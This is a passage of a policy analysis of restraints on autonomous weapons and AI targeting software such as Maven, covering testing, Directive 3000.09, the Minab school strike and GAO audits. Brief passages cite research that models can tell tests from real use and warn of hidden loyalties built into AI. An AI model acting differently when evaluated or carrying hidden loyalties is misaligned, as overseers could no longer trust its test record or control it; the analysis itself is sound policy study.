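Drones that run the same software share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object in an operation (an invented figure). If the mistakes are independent, about 10 drones will attack the wrong object each time. If the mistakes all come from one flaw, triggered by a kind of camouflage that appears in 1 percent of operations, usually no drones will make the mistake, but in about one operation out of a hundred all 1,000 will. The average is the same, but a commander would have good reason to fear the shared flaw more. Scharre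 gave a similar warning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

Commanders will probably stay cautious longest in peacetime and near civilians, as they did with Brimstone. Their caution is likely to weaken first where jamming cuts the radio link and soldiers are dying.

### Recognition and proof

Weapons were held back because their software could not reject false targets over a wide area, or because nobody would pay for the trials to show that it could. Better AI reduces the first problem. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, and a model that considers the surroundings as well as the vehicle should be less likely to mistake a tractor in a farmyard for a tank. It will still struggle to tell friend from enemy when both drive the same tanks.

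Proving that the software works gets harder. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If engineers released a new version every two weeks and testers started again each time, one weapon would need 78,000 trials a year. In practice, testers would reuse recorded images, which cost almost nothing to run through each new version. But those images show the enemy's old camouflage and decoys, so this method works worst against an enemy who adapts.

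Software that plans is even harder to test than software that only recognizes targets. A mission with 10 decisions and four options for each has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Testers can try only a sample and have to guess which ones matter. A good test record is also weaker evidence if a general-purpose model might behave differently in a real operation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from real use.

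The Pentagon is not well prepared for this kind of testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article, describes a GAO review that found the Pentagon's policies did not fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. Frequently updated software depends on those practices. In 2026, GAO found that seven of the eight programs then on the Pentagon's five-year fast track still had immature technologies.

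The military accepts new lieutenants it cannot certify and does not put them through 3,000 trials, so an engineer could fairly question holding AI to a stricter standard of proof. But a lieutenant's mistakes usually affect only one platoon, and the Army can ask the lieutenant what happened. The need for proof could therefore become a stronger objection as AI improves, though only if officials insist on it. Russia has fielded the V2U without publishing any evidence of how often it hits the right target.

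### Service identity

Military services resisted machines when they controlled their own purchases and saw the machines as replacements for the people they valued most. More capable AI could strengthen that resistance in one area, air combat, because a jet that can win a dogfight by itself is a more credible replacement for a fighter pilot than the X-47B was.

The condition is failing elsewhere. The new Autonomous Warfare Command, if Congress funds it, would take some purchases away from the services. The Air Force already has a reason to automate its pilotless jets, because it plans for one pilot to command several of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Pentagon stresses in its strategy documents that AI is there to support personnel rather than replace them. This may be sincere, and it also avoids a fight with the services.

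The military services' attachment to their traditional roles will probably keep delaying machines that replace pilots and captains. It does little to slow the adoption of cheap drones and almost nothing to slow the adoption of headquarters software.

### Money

Armed robots lost out in budgets when they were expensive for what they could do and no powerful official had made them a priority. Neither condition holds now. A small drone costs far less than the nearly $3 million the Army expected to pay for each Robotic Combat Vehicle, and Hegseth has made drones a priority.

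Money and manufacturing capacity still limit how many autonomous weapons the military can buy and use, including cheap drones. By early December, Congress had not approved the $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed thin munitions stocks and the limits of the defense industry.

Getting drones from different manufacturers to work together is another obstacle. Each manufacturer sells its own control software, which works mainly with its own drones, and CSIS found that Army units were struggling with tablet software that did not suit them. In May 2026 the Army brought its contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado for Operation Jailbreak, an attempt to make their systems compatible. More capable AI could help, since much of this work is writing code. But it cannot make the Navy and the Air Force agree to share a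 system, and it does not produce explosives or motors.

These problems slow remotely operated drone programs as much as autonomous ones. They limit the number of drones, but they give officials no reason to keep a person in charge of choosing targets.

### The directive and the phrase "in the loop"

Directive 3000.09 could stop a weapon only if leaders kept the directive in place, a service asked for approval, and senior officials were willing to refuse. No refusal is publicly known. The directive was still in place at the end of 2026, when a rewrite was three months overdue.

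More capable AI should bring more weapons within the directive's scope. Just Security mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually need review. But the officials who decide are under pressure to approve. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That under secretary is now in charge of speeding up AI across the department and has one of the three votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter development.

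A law would be harder to weaken. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would put the reviews into law, require weapons to have a fail-safe way for people to take manual control, and require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Software that learned from examples may not have any logic that an investigator can read. Engineers could log the software's inputs and the score it gave each object, but those records wouldn't show why it gave that score. If officials enforced the requirement strictly, it might hold back the most advanced models more than the simple ones.

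Doctrine restrained autonomous weapons while officers believed they were banned and did not want them badly enough to check. That belief has lasted. In April 2026, President Trump told *Time* that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. But more capable AI makes it easier to keep that promise in name only. If software finds and ranks the target and recommends a weapon, an officer with little left to decide still makes the lethal decision by clicking "approve."

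### Companies and treaties

Refusal by outsiders could work only if every capable supplier refused or the governments that wanted the weapon accepted a binding rule, and neither has happened. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, with exceptions of at most a year. CSIS recommends that the military own its drone-control software outright, partly to protect it from decisions by a company's chief executive.

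AI progress could still give companies more influence over some systems, such as software that plans a whole campaign. Such software might depend on the strongest general-purpose models, which only a few companies make, so replacements would be hard to find if those companies jointly refused to supply them. A refusal would matter much less for the seeker in a drone, which needs only a small model and ordinary commercial parts like those in the V2U.

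### Software that chooses targets for people

So far each restraint has applied to machines that carry weapons, but an army can get much of the benefit of autonomous targeting without such machines. Software gathers images and other intelligence, marks objects that look like targets, ranks them, and suggests which aircraft or missile should strike each one. An officer approves the suggestion, and a crew attacks with an ordinary bomb.

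The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not treat software that advises a person as a weapon, so the software does not have to go to the three officials. The 2023 version has testing rules for weapons that use AI, but not for software that only makes recommendations. NOTUS's statement that the directive does not cover the use of AI and specific testing for it is therefore correct only for that software.

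The other restraints are just as weak for this kind of software. No turret moves without a command, so commanders see no physical hazard. Pilots keep their jobs and get more targets. The military has no vehicle to buy, and the software satisfies the doctrine of keeping a human in the loop. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, the best-known software of this kind, a program of record, which SWORDS and MAARS never became.

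Some checks remain. Commanders consult military lawyers in their headquarters, as KTVZ describes, and the laws of war apply to every strike. Officers have relied on target lists drawn up by their staffs for as long as air forces have existed. If the person approving the list has the time and information to reject a bad entry, software could reduce mistakes by detecting a school that a tired analyst missed.

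Human review becomes less reliable when the list of recommended targets grows faster than the staff checking it. If 1 percent of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, reviewers who catch nine mistakes in ten let one wrong target through, and reviewers who catch only half let five through. Reviewers who see that the software is nearly always right have less reason to look hard, which is how Patriot crews came to trust their system before 2003. More accurate software can therefore come with worse checking, so the total number of mistakes could rise or fall.

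### CSIS's wider definition

CSIS proposed in 2026 that the Pentagon treat command software as a weapon if it can select and attack targets with no further human decision. The same definition would cover munitions that can do this. CSIS argues that the decision to kill is increasingly made in software, so a rule about drones regulates the wrong part of the system.

That wording would leave Maven out as long as an officer approves each target. But CSIS also writes that the rule would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, a far larger category that would include Maven and perhaps a program that decides which drone gets fuel first. The first version closes little of the gap today, though it would matter once officers no longer approve each target. The second would send a lot of ordinary software to a review procedure with almost no known record of use.

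Just Security opposes an overhaul and would rather make the existing terms more precise, for example by settling how tightly bound a "specific target group" has to be. But it accepts that the place of AI agents in the directive is unclear, and that the Iran war has shown AI automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. Its disagreement with CSIS is therefore mostly about method. CSIS also wants the military to experiment with autonomy immediately and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It proposes its wider definition as part of a plan to field these systems faster under clearer rules, which critics of the systems may not have wanted.

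A separate rule for advisory software may be more practical than either approach. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego asked what would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and whether the group then in charge of drone purchases had anyone assigned to reduce civilian harm. The relevant parts of the Senate draft cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so its records requirement might apply to software like Maven. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked for safeguards in the same bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. None of this had become law by early December.

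### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the system searches satellite pictures, drone video, social media and data bought from brokers for people and objects of interest. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to analyze targets faster.

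A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on the number of reviewers. Fifty officers on duty around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and five would have had about seven. Planners also prepare many targets long before a war starts. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked the list or how often they rejected an entry, and those figures would be better evidence of human judgment than the total number of targets.

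One American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek recounts press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that month that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

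These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. If the intelligence was outdated, even perfect software would have recommended the wrong building. If officers ignored a warning, they had the information and authority to stop the strike and didn't use them. If officers relied too much on the software, human approval was a weaker safeguard than official statements suggest. In each version, a person reportedly made the final decision, so having a "human in the loop" did not prevent the deaths. Until the findings are published, it is unclear whether AI caused the mistake at Minab.

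Directive 3000.09 probably would not have applied to any step of this, which is the strongest evidence that restraints on autonomous weapons do not automatically carry over to other uses of AI in war.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

The Pentagon has guidance for AI that isn't a weapon. A 2021 memorandum set out six principles for responsible AI, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. On October 14, 2026, GAO reported on whether the department was following them.

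GAO auditors surveyed 10 parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Every office had taken at least one step to apply the principle on oversight. But four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

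GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common the problems are, while the department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. NPR adds that some projects were at an early stage, which would excuse some missing steps. The survey took place between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 put speed first, so it can't show that strategy's effects.

The evidence on staffing doesn't depend on the sample. The division for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest. The council that was supposed to settle problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. GAO recommended that the department define the council's job and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed, but had done neither by October 22.

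Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles are in a memorandum, not a department instruction. Unlike a directive, which binds the whole department, this guidance depends on offices choosing to follow it and on someone having time to ask. GAO notes that the January strategy also redefined responsible AI to mean using models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

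### Soldiers who can refuse

One argument for keeping people in armed forces, separate from the risk of accidents, is that it makes coups harder. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who wants to seize a country by force has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If machines do the soldiers' work and obey a few leaders, those leaders need far fewer people to cooperate.

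The number of people who could refuse to take part could shrink a great deal. At the Ukrainian ratio of three to six people per drone, keeping 1,000 drones in the air at once takes 3,000 to 6,000 people. If one operator commands 100 drones, it takes 10. The paper also warns that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which would be hard to detect in testing.

Soldiers are an unreliable check, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese army went in without him. A machine might be a better check if its makers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, as the paper recommends. But the Pentagon has been moving away from models that can refuse. The appeals court that upheld the ban on Anthropic worried that overly constrained models would shut down during an operation. A military can reasonably want a weapon that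 won't shut down in battle, but such a weapon would also be useful to someone planning a coup. Designers would have to train it to tell a battle from a coup, which is harder than training it to recognize a tank.

None of the twelve programs is known to have stalled because of this worry, but it matters here because autonomy removes an unwritten restraint, soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Targeting software keeps soldiers involved but may still weaken that restraint, since a pilot who receives only coordinates has little basis for refusing.

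### Machines that fight at machine speed

The argument against keeping people involved is that an opponent may not do the same. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American officials have suggested the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) and Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examine this pressure. A side that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to delegate the decision to machines even if both would prefer that nobody did. Each may do so just because it fears that the other already has.

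The argument is sound for missiles coming at a ship, and navies accepted it decades ago, but it is weaker for an attack on a target that will still be there in ten minutes. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose targets on their screens during a drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, while software could steer the drones if the signal failed, according to Just Security. This let Ukraine avoid much of the jamming problem while people still chose the targets.

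Speed also creates danger. Scharre compares a war between autonomous systems with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but no outside authority can stop a battle between two armies. Horowitz worries that the prospect of fighting at such speed could make a government more willing to strike first in a crisis.

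Rivals could agree to keep certain decisions slow, as the Senate draft would do for American nuclear launches. Until they do, the pressure to remove human approval will be strongest in defensive systems, where a person cannot keep up. Officials who argue that human approval is too slow for other uses should have to show that battles are lost because of the delay in approving strikes, not the delay in finding targets or getting drones to them. More capable AI could strengthen their case by shortening the other steps until human approval is the slowest.

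### Verdicts

The table gives separate judgments of each restraint for autonomous weapons and for software that recommends targets. Confidence is highest where war or official decisions have already tested the condition.

| Restraint | Its condition at the end of 2026 | Against more capable autonomous weapons | Against targeting software | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Authority remains; leaders now penalize delay | Holds in peacetime and near civilians, weakens in a major war | Weak, because nothing looks dangerous | Medium |
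| Poor recognition | Failing for vehicles; friend and enemy still hard to separate | Weakens steadily | Weakens steadily | High |
| Proof by testing | Depends on officials who insist on it | Could get stronger, but only if enforced | Weak, with guidance instead of binding rules | Medium |
| Service identity | Holds for jobs that services prize | Delays pilotless fighters, not cheap drones | Almost none | Medium |
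| Money | No longer an objection to small drones | Limits numbers through supply and integration | Almost none | High |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with a rewrite overdue | Slows some offensive weapons; leaders can waive or change it | Does not apply | Medium |
| Doctrine | The phrase survives, and many still believe in a ban | Weak once officers want the weapon | Satisfied by one person's approval | Medium |
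| Outside refusal | No united suppliers and no binding treaty | Almost none for drones | Some, if the few leading AI companies acted together | High for drones, low for software |
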